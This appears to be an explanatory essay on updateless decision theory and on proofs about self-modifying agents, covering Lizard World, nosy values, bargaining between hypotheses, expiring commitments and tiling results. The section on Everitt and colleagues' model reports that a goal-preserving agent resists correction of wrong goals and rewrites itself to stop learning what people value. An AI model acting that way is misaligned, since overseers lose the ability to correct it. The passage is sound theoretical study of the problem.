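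People who say that an updateless agent pays Omega assume that nothing else in its prior would make it refuse. Demski finds this hard to believe of an agent that can learn, because learning about a world it did not expect requires a broad prior, one that gives some probability to a huge range of worlds. The usual example is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every world a computer program could generate, including many very odd ones, and favours those with short programs.

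### Lizard World

Suppose the agent's prior assigns probability one half to living on Earth, where Omega will approach it, and one half to living in Lizard World. The lizards admire updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward an agent whose policy is updateful, judging the policy partly by what the agent would have done on Earth. Demski does not specify the size of the reward. If it is $10,000, the two policies compare as follows.

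| Policy | Value on Earth, averaged over the coin | Value in Lizard World | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $4,950 | $0 | $2,475 |
| Refuse Omega | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The agent adopts the policy of refusing and then finds itself on Earth, where no lizard will reward it. If it considered that it was on Earth but ignored how the coin landed, it would pay Omega. But an updateless agent ignores both facts, so it refuses, even though it knows that the lizards who would reward refusal do not exist.

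No-mega creates a similar problem to Lizard World, but an agent on Earth can't be sure that it will never meet No-mega. The agent has overwhelming evidence that it is not in Lizard World, yet it still cannot act on that evidence. Other worlds in a broad prior might reward other behaviour, so the agent could end up obeying what Demski calls "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

Assuming even odds overstates the danger. If Lizard World has a probability of one in a million, its reward has to exceed about $4.95 billion before the agent refuses Omega. But a broad prior can include rewards of any size, so a low probability protects the agent only if there is a limit to how much the agent can value a reward.

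### Nosy neighbours

One reader objected that an updateless agent can learn whatever it needs to. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation would show which is which. Without changing its prior, the agent can adopt the policy of doing the calculation and opening the envelope with the $100, or leaving both shut if there isn't time.

Demski answered with a counterexample, and later set it out in full in *Geometric UDT*. People are about to switch on an extremely powerful machine. They know that they ultimately value either puppies or rainbows, and they give each a probability of one half. Within three seconds, the machine will be able to tell which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong thing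 is worth nothing.

| The machine's policy | Expected value if each hypothesis counts only its own world | Expected value if both hypotheses are nosy |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to find out what people value and make that, so an updateless machine does so.

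The hypotheses in the last column are what Diffractor, another contributor to these discussions, called nosy neighbours. If people value rainbows, they want rainbows just as much in the world where people value puppies. A policy of always making rainbows is then worth 200 if rainbows are the right answer and nothing if they are not, which averages 100. The machine therefore makes rainbows whatever it finds out, and people get no puppies even if they value them.

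An agent's values can be "nosy", meaning they depend on what happens in another world, if some fact in this world shows what would happen there. A detailed simulation would be enough, and mathematics might be too, since some computation may closely describe the other world. Someone who cares what happens in a mathematical game even when nobody is playing it already has nosy values. Beliefs can have the same effect, as in Lizard World, where the agent's reward depends on what it would have done on Earth. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, and so does not want to assign such hypotheses zero probability.

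One commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer. If the values under each hypothesis apply equally to both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that people's values really are evenly split. But if people value only one of the two and don't know which, the machine has missed an easy chance to find out. Another commenter blamed the machine's instructions and suggested telling it to care only that its actual output matches the values it discovers. That might deal with nosy values, but it would not remove a nosy belief such as Lizard World from the prior.

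### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two ways of saying that an updateless agent should eventually learn. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the probabilities it would have if it updated on everything it had observed by week n.

Learning-UDT requires that for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. Whatever the agent has learned, its decisions must eventually be the ones it would have planned with that knowledge. The condition covers P₀, so the agent must end up doing what is best according to its original prior. The same acts must therefore come to be best according to all these sets of probabilities.

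In Omega's weekly series, the agent should pay every week according to P₀, but refuse every week according to its beliefs after Omega reports tails, so no agent can satisfy Learning-UDT in that series. An agent can satisfy it only if its prior excludes links of this kind between possible worlds, or at least those that last forever.

Demski compares this restriction to a common assumption in learning theory that the environment contains no traps, which are mistakes an agent can never undo. Nobody thinks the assumption is true of the real world, but without it an agent may not be able to explore safely. A bounded agent might meet the restriction without trying, because it can believe in only finitely many links at a time. Demski leaves open whether anyone can construct a prior that meets the restriction and is rich enough for learning.

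Eventual Learning requires less of the prior. In week t, the agent follows the updateless policy for Pₙ with n = f(t), where f grows without limit and never decreases. The agent's decisions can lag behind its evidence, but they eventually take all of it into account. If f(t) = t, there is no lag and the agent is fully updateful.

Suppose f(t) is t/2, rounded down, so the agent always acts on what it knew halfway back to the start. Omega first appears in week 10 and reports tails. The agent is using its beliefs from week 5, which give heads a probability of one half, so it pays. In week 19 it uses its beliefs from week 9 and pays for the tenth time. In week 20 it uses its beliefs from week 10, which include the report of tails, and stops paying. It has paid $1,000, and by the prior its ten payments were worth $49,500.

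If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the same agent never stops paying, because the beliefs it uses never include the result of the current toss. Demski wants an agent to behave this way. If the agent has also seen enough by week 10 to rule out Lizard World, then from week 20 the possibility of Lizard World no longer makes it refuse Omega.

A slower schedule lengthens both delays. If f(t) is the base-2 logarithm of t, rounded down, the agent doesn't use what it learned in week 10 until week 1,024. It pays Omega 1,014 times for the single coin, but it may also spend those weeks trying to please lizards. Any schedule of this kind treats a fair coin and a fantasy alike, because it depends only on the age of the evidence. Demski offers Eventual Learning only to show what is wrong with never learning, not as a requirement of rationality.

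### The wish to bind one's later self

The main objection is that an agent with a reliable way to lock itself into paying would never reach the point where it was supposed to learn. In week 10, the agent is still using its beliefs from week 5. By those beliefs, a payment in week 20 is worth $4,950, exactly as much as a payment in week 10, so paying for another fifty weeks, from week 20 to week 69, would be worth $247,500. If the agent can lock itself into those payments, it has a strong reason to do so in week 10, and that reason remains until the end of week 19.

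Demski gives this objection to an imaginary interlocutor, who argues that an agent that updates is dynamically inconsistent and has an incentive to make itself updateless. The interlocutor also objects to Learning-UDT, arguing that an agent is deluding itself if its prior excludes lasting links between worlds when such links are possible in reality. Demski concedes, at least for now, that both the weekly series and Lizard World are possible.

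Demski's reply about the incentive is partly technical. In 2024, no known theorem showed that an updateless agent would keep its own design, though Demski and colleagues have since sketched results of that kind. The larger point is that a wish to bind oneself is only as sound as the beliefs behind it. An agent that starts with a broad prior is ignorant, and may bind itself for reasons that seem good under its prior but are foolish. Demski accepts that if the agent can trust its prior, being updateless is best wherever updating is best, and in other cases too.

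The interlocutor answers that an agent has no choice but to trust its prior. The philosopher Ben Levinstein has shown that if an agent rates sets of beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions, it tends to rate its own highest. Demski objects that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are better than hers because he has seen more, without knowing what they are. She can express her trust by the rule

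P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = y) = y,

which means that if she learns that Bob gives X a probability of y, she will too. She may trust her own later beliefs in the same way. The interlocutor calls this ordinary updating, for which Alice's prior already provides. Demski doubts that it always can, because her prior would need room for every set of beliefs Bob might have, and his may be as complicated as hers.

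Demski then imagines that people know exactly what they value and can build an updateless machine to pursue it, and asks which prior they should give the machine. The interlocutor suggests their own. But people cannot write down their own prior, so the machine would have to work it out. Suppose it has two candidates, and the wrong one is so bad that acting on an even mixture of both would be catastrophic, judged by the right one. The interlocutor agrees that the machine should find out which is right and discard the other. Demski replies that people, too, are still working out which prior they endorse, so they should not be updateless about that.

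This answer works better for Lizard World than for the coin. An agent may well decide that it should never have given Lizard World a probability of one half, but it has no such doubt about the coin, which was as fair as it believed. If it updates only on which prior is right, it will keep paying Omega every week, like the open-minded agent that Macé and colleagues describe. Anyone who thinks it should stop in week 20 has to explain why it should also drop a belief that was correct when formed.

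A reader doubted that even the limited kind of updating is safe, since in some world in the prior, agents could be punished for revising which beliefs they endorse. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen if doing so gave clean results, as long as the resulting theory still worked reasonably well when the assumption was false.

### Whether odd hypotheses matter so much

A broad prior that includes Lizard World also includes worlds that reward the opposite behaviour. One reader argued that the lizards therefore affect the agent only if the worlds that reward what they want outweigh those that reward the opposite. Demski admitted overstating the problem but did not expect everything to cancel out.

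If the rewards are large, the worlds that reward refusal and those that reward paying have to be closely balanced for the payoffs on Earth to settle the choice. Suppose Earth has half the prior, and the other half is split between worlds that give the agent $1 million for refusing Omega and worlds that give it $1 million for paying. Earth contributes $2,475 to the case for paying. If the worlds that reward refusal have a quarter of a percentage point more of the prior than those that reward paying, they add a net $2,500 to the case for refusing, so the agent refuses.

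Another reader asked why this was a special problem for updateless agents. An ordinary learner might also start out confident that a god who never intervenes in the world will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski answered that several things protect an ordinary learner. Evidence can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis, a preference for simple hypotheses can make it unlikely from the start, and people can correct the learner's estimates of what its actions are worth.

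For an updateless agent, only the starting probability matters, so later evidence and correction do not reduce the influence of Lizard World. A preference for simplicity may not help much either, because the hypothesis doesn't have to single out Earth. The lizards could reward updateful behaviour in every world.

The difference is smaller than this suggests, because a god who never intervenes leaves no evidence for the ordinary learner to use. But an updateless agent has the apple problem too, and its choices can also depend on worlds that its evidence has ruled out.

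The same reader thought that a reasonable prior would give such gods little probability, and that philosophy, rather than learning, has to work out what a reasonable prior contains. Macé and colleagues' original proposal allows for this, since an agent may revise its prior after reflecting on how to choose one, as well as after awareness growth. This is a fair account of where good priors come from, but a bounded agent has to act before the philosophy is finished. If it has already locked in a policy, a better prior will come too late to change it.

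A comment beneath Demski's post instead proposes that an agent be updateless about physical facts but learn about logical ones. Such an agent would keep paying forever if the demand depended on a coin flip, but not if it depended on a digit of π that the agent had worked out. It would still have trouble with Lizard World, because whether it lives there is a physical question.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

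Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that an updateless agent could treat its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. It would follow a policy they could all agree on instead of averaging over them with fixed weights. The weights would then depend on the bargain, so heads and tails might get unequal weights even for a fair coin.

Omega's game is an awkward case for this, because an agent in the world where the coin landed tails only loses by paying and can get nothing in return from the world where it landed heads. Demski supposes that paying is part of some larger agreement and gives a toy calculation in which Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails. This is the Nash bargaining solution if both sides would get nothing without an agreement.

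| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average pays all five times, and one that maximises the product pays twice. The second agent stops because each payment takes a larger share of what it has left, not because it has learned anything about the coin. If it started with $50,000 and there were no limit on the number of demands, it would pay about 247 times, giving away just under half its money.

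The result depends heavily on what happens if the two sides don't agree. The obvious fallback is that the agent refuses Omega and keeps its $500 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Compared with that, any payment is a loss for the tails world, so the two sides would never agree to pay. Demski describes the whole analysis as hand-wavy.

*Geometric UDT* proposes an explicit rule. Let b be the policy an updateful agent would follow. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

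Πᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, b)],

which is the product, over all the hypotheses Hᵢ, of how much each expects to gain compared with b. No hypothesis may end up worse off than it would be if the agent simply updated. (The rule has to state this separately, because, as a commenter noticed, two losses multiplied together look like a gain.) In the nosy version of puppies and rainbows, this prevents the machine from always making rainbows, since the puppy hypothesis would lose everything.

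The rule's advice about Omega depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying can only lose money under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses. If "Omega is playing with a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under it. Whoever divides up the prior is therefore still deciding which facts the agent should disregard.

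Lizard World is a problem here too. The lizards reward updateful behaviour, which is the agent's default if there is no bargain. The Lizard World hypothesis therefore does worse if the agent pays Omega, and it can block payment unless it gets something in return.

Demski also points out that if two hypotheses are exact opposites, one can gain only if the other loses, so the best the pair can do is gain nothing. That makes the whole product zero, even for a bargain that would help every other hypothesis. If a prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an opposite, no bargain can improve on updating. This is a serious problem because the proposal is meant to help agents with broad priors.

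### Choosing a policy after a little thought

An agent could instead think briefly, choose a policy, and let that policy determine how to use whatever the agent works out later. Demski (abramdemski) proposed this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The proposal uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. An agent with time for n steps runs the algorithm for a much smaller number, f(n), and picks the policy that looks best at that stage. It then completes the remaining steps and does what the policy prescribes given the results.

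Suppose Omega's demand depends on a digit of π that takes 500 steps to compute, and the agent has time for a million. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps, when it doesn't know the digit, so it commits to paying. It can still compute the digit later for other uses. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses after 1,000 steps. By then it knows the digit, and it refuses to pay if the digit puts it on the losing side.

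Choosing early also helps in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it can work out a policy that the agent chose after very little thought. The agent therefore chooses early to leave the smaller prize, and the predictor fills the other box.

The drawback is that after 20 steps of thought an agent may not know enough to choose a sensible policy. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay in more cases, but also makes it slower to stop believing in absurd possibilities. Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f.

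Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look out for demands like Omega's from the beginning and settle its answer as soon as it found one. abramdemski replied that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested adding an earlier stage, in which the agent would decide how to use its knowledge in the next one. Soto thought that extra stages would better protect the agent from facts it should disregard, but only by giving more control to a stage at which the agent knows almost nothing, so his trade-off would remain.

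The chosen policy is also locked in. It might include ways of improving itself, but nothing guarantees that. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without regretting its earlier choices, and did not expect this method to produce one.

### Commitments that expire

In the discussion under Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy suggested another compromise, which is to let the agent bind itself for a limited time. Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to ask how an agent should act on its picture of the world without asking how it could have learned that picture. In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns from its rewards will learn to leave the smaller prize because it gets more money when it does.

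Omega's game is harder to learn. Kosoy does not see how any agent could learn from experience that its winnings after heads depend on what it would have done after tails. But an agent that can commit itself before each toss can test this by committing to pay in some weeks and not in others, and seeing whether it gets $10,000 when the coin lands heads.

Demski worried that the agent would make foolish commitments before it knew much about the world and suffer for them forever. Kosoy answered, "The precommitments have to expire after some finite time." Demski agreed that this generally works, except in commitment races.

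If a new coin is tossed every week, an agent could commit to paying for a year, see that it had made money, and renew the commitment. If a single toss settles the whole weekly series and the agent makes the same commitment beforehand, then after tails it would pay 52 times and lose $5,200. It would then let the commitment lapse and stop paying, as with Eventual Learning.

Kosoy thought that the agent might choose the time limit for itself. However, a two-year commitment in this series is better than a one-year commitment by the agent's prior, and a three-year commitment is better still, so there is no best finite length, just as Eve has no best finite number of pieces of apple. Demski listed some ways to set a limit. The agent could name a limit immediately or set a date by which it would have to name one. It could also count down through the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past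 infinity, because every such countdown still ends.

A longer limit is not always better in practice, because a foolish commitment does more damage the longer it lasts. Demski saw the same difficulty in choosing f, because a function that is too slow leaves the agent worse off. Demski hoped for an account of rationality that would settle such choices.

A commitment that expires can also be worse than none. If Omega offers a single prize for a hundred weekly payments of $10, an agent bound for only a year stops paying too early to qualify, and its policy has an expected loss of $260 under the prior. To avoid this, the agent has to know the length of the series before it sets the limit, or be willing to renew the commitment after it learns that the coin landed tails.

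Kosoy does not claim that every sophisticated agent must be able to commit itself, and is not convinced that Omega's game is a fair test of such an agent. An agent that expected to face such games could instead build a successor that can make commitments.

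## What has been proved about agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that never wants to drop its policy does not need a lock to stop itself from doing so. Several researchers have therefore asked when an agent that can change its policy, or build a successor with a different one, would choose to keep the policy it has. Their proofs all depend on strong assumptions, some of which exclude Omega.

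### A model in which every action names the next policy

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can rewrite itself at every step. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation. Each action has two parts, what the agent does in the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. If the agent names its current policy, it stays as it is.

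The names for policies could be computer programs. A policy must specify a response to every possible history, and histories include the names the agent has already chosen. There are therefore always more policies than names, so some policies have no name.

The agent receives between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step and multiplies later utility by a discount factor d for each step of delay. Its total discounted future utility is at most 1/(1 − d), which is 10 if d is 0.9.

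Rewriting can also change the agent's goals. Whether the agent wants such a change depends on how it evaluates its future. Let h be the history so far and h′ the history after one more step. What Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent gives an action a that names the policy π′ the score

Q(h, a, π′) = E[u(h′) + d × V(π′, h′)],

where E is the expected value, u measures utility by the agent's present goals, and V(π′, h′) is the value, by those same goals, of letting π′ take over.

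An ignorant agent uses its current policy in place of π′, as though rewriting itself would not change what it does later. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goals it will have at that step.

| Agent | Goals by which it judges the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Present or new | Seeks it |
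| Ignorant | Its present goals | Present | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goals | New | Avoids any change that would make its later actions worse |

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its goal of winning with a goal that every outcome satisfies completely. A hedonistic agent makes the change because the new goal gives every future the highest possible score. An ignorant agent sees no harm in the change and may make it by accident. A realistic agent leaves its goal alone because it still wants to win and foresees that the change would make it stop trying.

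### Why a realistic agent keeps its policy

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, its actions under any policy it later adopts will be as good, by its original goals, as those it would have taken under the first.

The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent names a policy that would respond badly to some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, this choice lowers its expected utility, so an optimal agent names a better policy. The policy it names therefore acts optimally at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to the policy after that.

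The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example by making its code faster. It may also adopt a policy that would act badly in situations its own choices never lead to. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, so an agent that chose a different optimal policy might still have changed for the worse. Everitt and colleagues prove that no optimal policy does this.

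The theorem requires that the agent know exactly what each rewriting would do and that nobody else be able to alter the agent. It also requires what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence, which means that the agent's utility and observations depend on what it does in the world and not on which policies it has named.

Omega violates modification-independence because, if Omega examines the agent's code on Tuesday, the agent's chance of receiving $10,000 depends on the policy the agent named on Monday. The theorem is therefore consistent with the argument that a causal agent should rewrite itself before Omega arrives.

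When nobody reads the agent's policy, the plan that was best before the toss is still best after it, so the agent has no reason to bind itself. Everitt and colleagues show that being able to rewrite itself does not give an agent a commitment problem it didn't already have.

A realistic agent protects a bad policy as firmly as a good one. If its designers gave it the wrong goals, it will resist correction. If they meant its goals to change as it learned what people value, it will want to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove its habit of occasionally trying unpromising actions, even though it might need that habit to discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

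### How small errors can grow

A bounded agent cannot always find the optimal policy. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model to study agents that fall short of perfect rationality in one of four ways. For each kind of error, they calculate how much future value an agent could lose in the worst case. In the table, ε is the size of the error. The examples use d = 0.9, so the most an agent could lose is 10, except in the last row, where it is 20.

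| Error | Worst-case loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice can be up to ε worse than the best one | ε/dᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − d) | With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 at step 1 and 10 by step 45 |
| The agent misjudges the utility of each step by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − d) | 0.2 with ε = 0.01 |
| The agent's probabilities are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − d) − 2/(1 − d(1 − ε)) | 1.65 with ε = 0.01 |
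| The agent discounts by d when the correct factor is a higher number, D | About (2Dᵏ − 1)/(1 − D), where k is the number of steps after which the agent gives a payoff half its weight | 8.5 with D = 0.95 |

Only the first of these losses grows with t. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong goals, probabilities or discounting chooses successors that are optimal by its own mistaken standard, so the ability to rewrite itself does not increase its loss. That loss can still be large, as it is for the impatient agent in the last row.

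An agent that makes slightly suboptimal choices can end up behaving much worse. Suppose the discount factor d is 0.9 and the agent tolerates choices up to 0.1 worse than the best. At each step, it can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 0. Its first policy takes the action worth 1 and replaces itself with a second policy, which does the same and replaces itself with a third, and so on. The first 44 policies all take the action worth 1, but every later policy takes the action worth 0.

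Judged from step 1, this plan loses 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the agent's tolerance. The loss looks larger as it comes closer:

| Step | Value still ahead that the agent will lose, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.31 |
| 23 | 0.98 |
| 34 | 3.14 |
| 45 | 10 |

If the agent could not rewrite itself and had to stay within 0.1 of the best choice at every step, it could never lose more than 0.1. When it can rewrite itself, its first policy meets that standard, but its later policies don't have to. By the time the loss is large, the agent is following a policy that no longer aims to avoid it.

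Large losses can also come early if the agent is unlucky. If the agent has a one per cent chance of seeing a certain signal at step 1, it can name a policy that wastes every later step if the signal appears. This reduces its expected utility by only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so the agent may tolerate it. The bound for suboptimal choices therefore limits only the average loss over what the agent might observe.

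These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this fast. They assume the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. Their limit on each error is also a simplification, since a real agent's mistakes would vary in size. How much the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts. If the future is worth less, the agent in the example has lost only 0.097. If its designers introduced discounting to make the calculations manageable and care about step 45 as much as step 1, they have lost nearly everything.

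The same difference appears in Omega's weekly series. With a weekly discount factor of 0.999, a policy of paying forever is worth $4.95 million by the prior. An agent that mistakenly refuses one week in a hundred, but recovers each time, keeps 99 per cent of that, or about $4.9 million. If it instead has a one per cent chance each week of mistakenly rewriting itself to always refuse, its policy is worth only about $446,000.

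### Trusting a successor of equal strength

In Everitt's model, the agent can calculate what every policy it might name would do. A bounded agent often can't, especially if it wants to build a successor more capable than itself. If it could work out all the successor's decisions in advance, it would have less need of a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore proposed in 2013 that a theory of trust between agents should satisfy the Vingean Principle, which requires the theory to allow for an agent that can't predict its successor's decisions and has to rely on general facts about how the successor makes them.

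Researchers say a design tiles if an agent with that design would choose to keep it, or to build successors that share it, as one tile repeats across a floor. The first work on tiling concerned agents that act only when they have proved that the act is safe.

Suppose such an agent considers building a successor that uses the same axioms and also acts only on proofs of safety. The agent can prove that its successor will never act without such a proof. The Alignment Forum's *tiling agents* explains that to trust the successor, the agent must also prove that whatever the successor concludes will be true. Because the successor uses the same axioms, the agent has to show that anything its own axioms can prove is true.

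A theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits what an agent can prove about its own reasoning and its successor's. Let S be any statement, such as "this act is safe". If a system of axioms can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. An agent that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that a disastrous act is safe. So an agent with consistent axioms cannot show in general that its own proofs are reliable, and it cannot show this for an equally strong successor either.

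The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms. But that successor could approve only one with still weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, even if the agent had set out to improve itself.

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, avoids the obstacle in a simple case. The agent proves that there will be proofs of safety in the future instead of proving safety directly, so it never has to infer "this is safe" from "there is a proof that this is safe". Someone outside who already trusts the axioms can make that inference and conclude that the successor's acts are safe, but the agent still cannot make it in general. Payor notes that somebody had suggested the idea thirteen years earlier.

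Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that chooses by expected utility can judge its successor's decisions likely to be good without proving that they are. Armstrong did not prove that such an agent would keep its design. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this for updateless agents.

### Results for updateless agents

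The simplest of their results concerns an agent that uses its prior to choose its whole policy at once. Suppose one of its possible policies includes self-modification. For example, the agent might rewrite itself on Monday so that it pays Omega on Tuesday. Another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting, by prescribing payment on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues assume that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, an assumption they call policy fairness. The agent therefore never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself.

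Omega is fair in this sense, because its prize depends on whether the agent would pay and not on how it came to be a payer. An updateless agent therefore has nothing to gain from rewriting itself before Omega's visit or during the weekly series. If Omega instead rewarded only agents whose code contained a table entry specifying that they pay, it would be unfair, and an updateless agent would want to add the entry.

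The result does not show that the policy is sensible. No-mega and the lizards of Lizard World also reward agents for what they would do, so they can be fair too. An updateless agent that refuses Omega to earn a reward from imaginary lizards does not want to rewrite itself either.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. A real agent has to do some new thinking each time it acts. They turn to an older version of updateless theory, in which the agent still uses its prior but chooses one act at a time. Such an agent can get stuck with a worse outcome, like the one in the coin game that settles for $10 because it expects its simulation to do the same. It might then want to rewrite itself to choose whole policies.

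One way to rule this out is to assume that any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good when its acts are judged one at a time. The agent then never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. This doesn't explain much, because, as Demski and colleagues admit, the assumption amounts to the agent believing its own decisions are good.

Their most detailed theorem replaces that assumption with five others, which they apply to an agent that is deciding now whether to force itself to perform some act later:

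- Each rewriting changes the agent's response to a single observation, and cannot force it to rewrite itself again.
- Rewriting itself to perform the later act has the same expected utility as behaving identically now, without the rewriting, and then performing that act anyway.
- The agent knows which rule it will use to make the later decision, although it may not know what the rule will pick.
- The act that the rule picks when it considers the later decision alone also belongs to the best combination of acts now and later.
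- The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice to its rule as it would by working out the best combination now.

Under these assumptions, forcing a later act is worth no more than the best combination of acts now and later. The agent expects its later self to do at least that well without being forced, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself. This proof fits the Vingean Principle better because the agent doesn't need to know what its later self will choose.

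The agent needs to know how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and regard the requirement as almost a breach of the principle. The assumption also allows the agent to overestimate its later choice, so an agent that trusts itself too much would satisfy the assumption and see no need to bind itself.

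The limit on rewriting is also severe. It excludes the agent in the earlier example whose first 44 policies each name the next. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax this limit but not remove it. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because some of its consequences are always still to come.

### Extending the results to bounded agents

*Understanding Trust: Project Update* describes a later paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust* (2025), which drops the assumption that rewriting always works. The paper no longer has a special class of self-modifying acts, and the agent assigns every act some chance of disrupting its computation. This seems closer to the situation of a real program, which could damage itself while doing something else.

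The problem is harder for agents that lack the computing power to work out all the consequences of their beliefs. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents whose beliefs come from logical inductors. Such an agent eventually trusts its own sequence of actions over any alternative it could compute efficiently, but only for a fixed number of steps.

Extending this to updateless agents has proved difficult. An updateless policy specifies a response to each possible observation, but a bounded agent also changes its mind by thinking, without observing anything new. Demski and colleagues therefore suggest that its policy should respond to its entire state of belief. But at any given time, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be too long to be among them. The inductor therefore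 has no probability for the belief state its policy must respond to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that handles such long statements, but Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about whether it leads to a good tiling theorem.

The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience* extends the theorem with five assumptions to an agent that can misjudge its later choice by up to ε. Rewriting itself can then look better to the agent than staying as it is by at most the same ε. If the agent learns from its rewards and its beliefs meet certain consistency conditions, its errors shrink towards zero on average, and so does its preference for rewriting itself.

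This result is more encouraging than that of Tětek and colleagues, but the two don't conflict. The note keeps the rule that one rewriting cannot force another, so it also excludes a chain of ever-worse successors.

One version of the note's result assumes, among other things, that the agent's choice in one situation tells it nothing about its choice in another. Another version requires the agent to keep trying every combination of choices forever, though less and less often. This requirement would be hard to apply to Omega's weekly series, because after tails the agent can learn from its experiments only that paying costs $100.

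Demski is leaving updateless agents aside for now. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a project on trust between updateful agents, in which one logical inductor represents human scientific progress and another represents progress by AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

### When a later choice is evidence of something else

An agent may have reason to replace its design even if it expects its later self to reason well. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example involving evidential decision theory (EDT). Alice and Bob each build a program, and each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can install an updateless program or one that never pays. She thinks Bob is equally likely to install either kind. Neither side can observe or predict what the other does.

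The two updateless programs would almost certainly make the same decision, so if Alice's program pays, that is strong evidence that Bob's program, if updateless, also pays. Alice's program therefore expects 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 from paying and about nothing from refusing, so it pays.

Alice follows evidential decision theory, but her choice of program gives her no evidence about which program Bob installs or what it does. She expects his program to send her $10 with probability one half whatever she chooses. Installing the updateless program is therefore worth $4 to her and installing the one that never pays is worth $5, so she installs the one that never pays.

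Finnveden thinks this holds more generally. An evidential agent wants its successor to cooperate with those whose decisions are correlated with the decision the agent makes when it builds the successor. It does not want the successor to cooperate because of the successor's own new correlations. It also wants the successor to find out more about whom the agent was correlated with.

In a discussion with Demski, Finnveden argued that the same problem arises if the first agent is already updateless. Under the same prior, its later decision may be correlated with facts that its earlier decision is not correlated with. The earlier self would not want its later self to act on those correlations. If so, an updateless agent could want to replace itself with something else.

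The example violates the fairness assumption of the five-assumption theorem. Installing a program that never pays is worth $5 to Alice, but installing the updateless program and then learning that it refuses to pay is worth about nothing, because its refusal is evidence that Bob's updateless program refuses too. Fairness requires these two values to be equal.

Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, so it is more useful to ask when a design tiles than whether it does. One could exclude Finnveden's case by assuming that a later act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. Demski sees this assumption as in the spirit of updateless theory, which already assumes that the world responds to what an agent does and not to its "ritual of cognition". On this view, deciding in advance and deciding later are two rituals that lead to the same behaviour.

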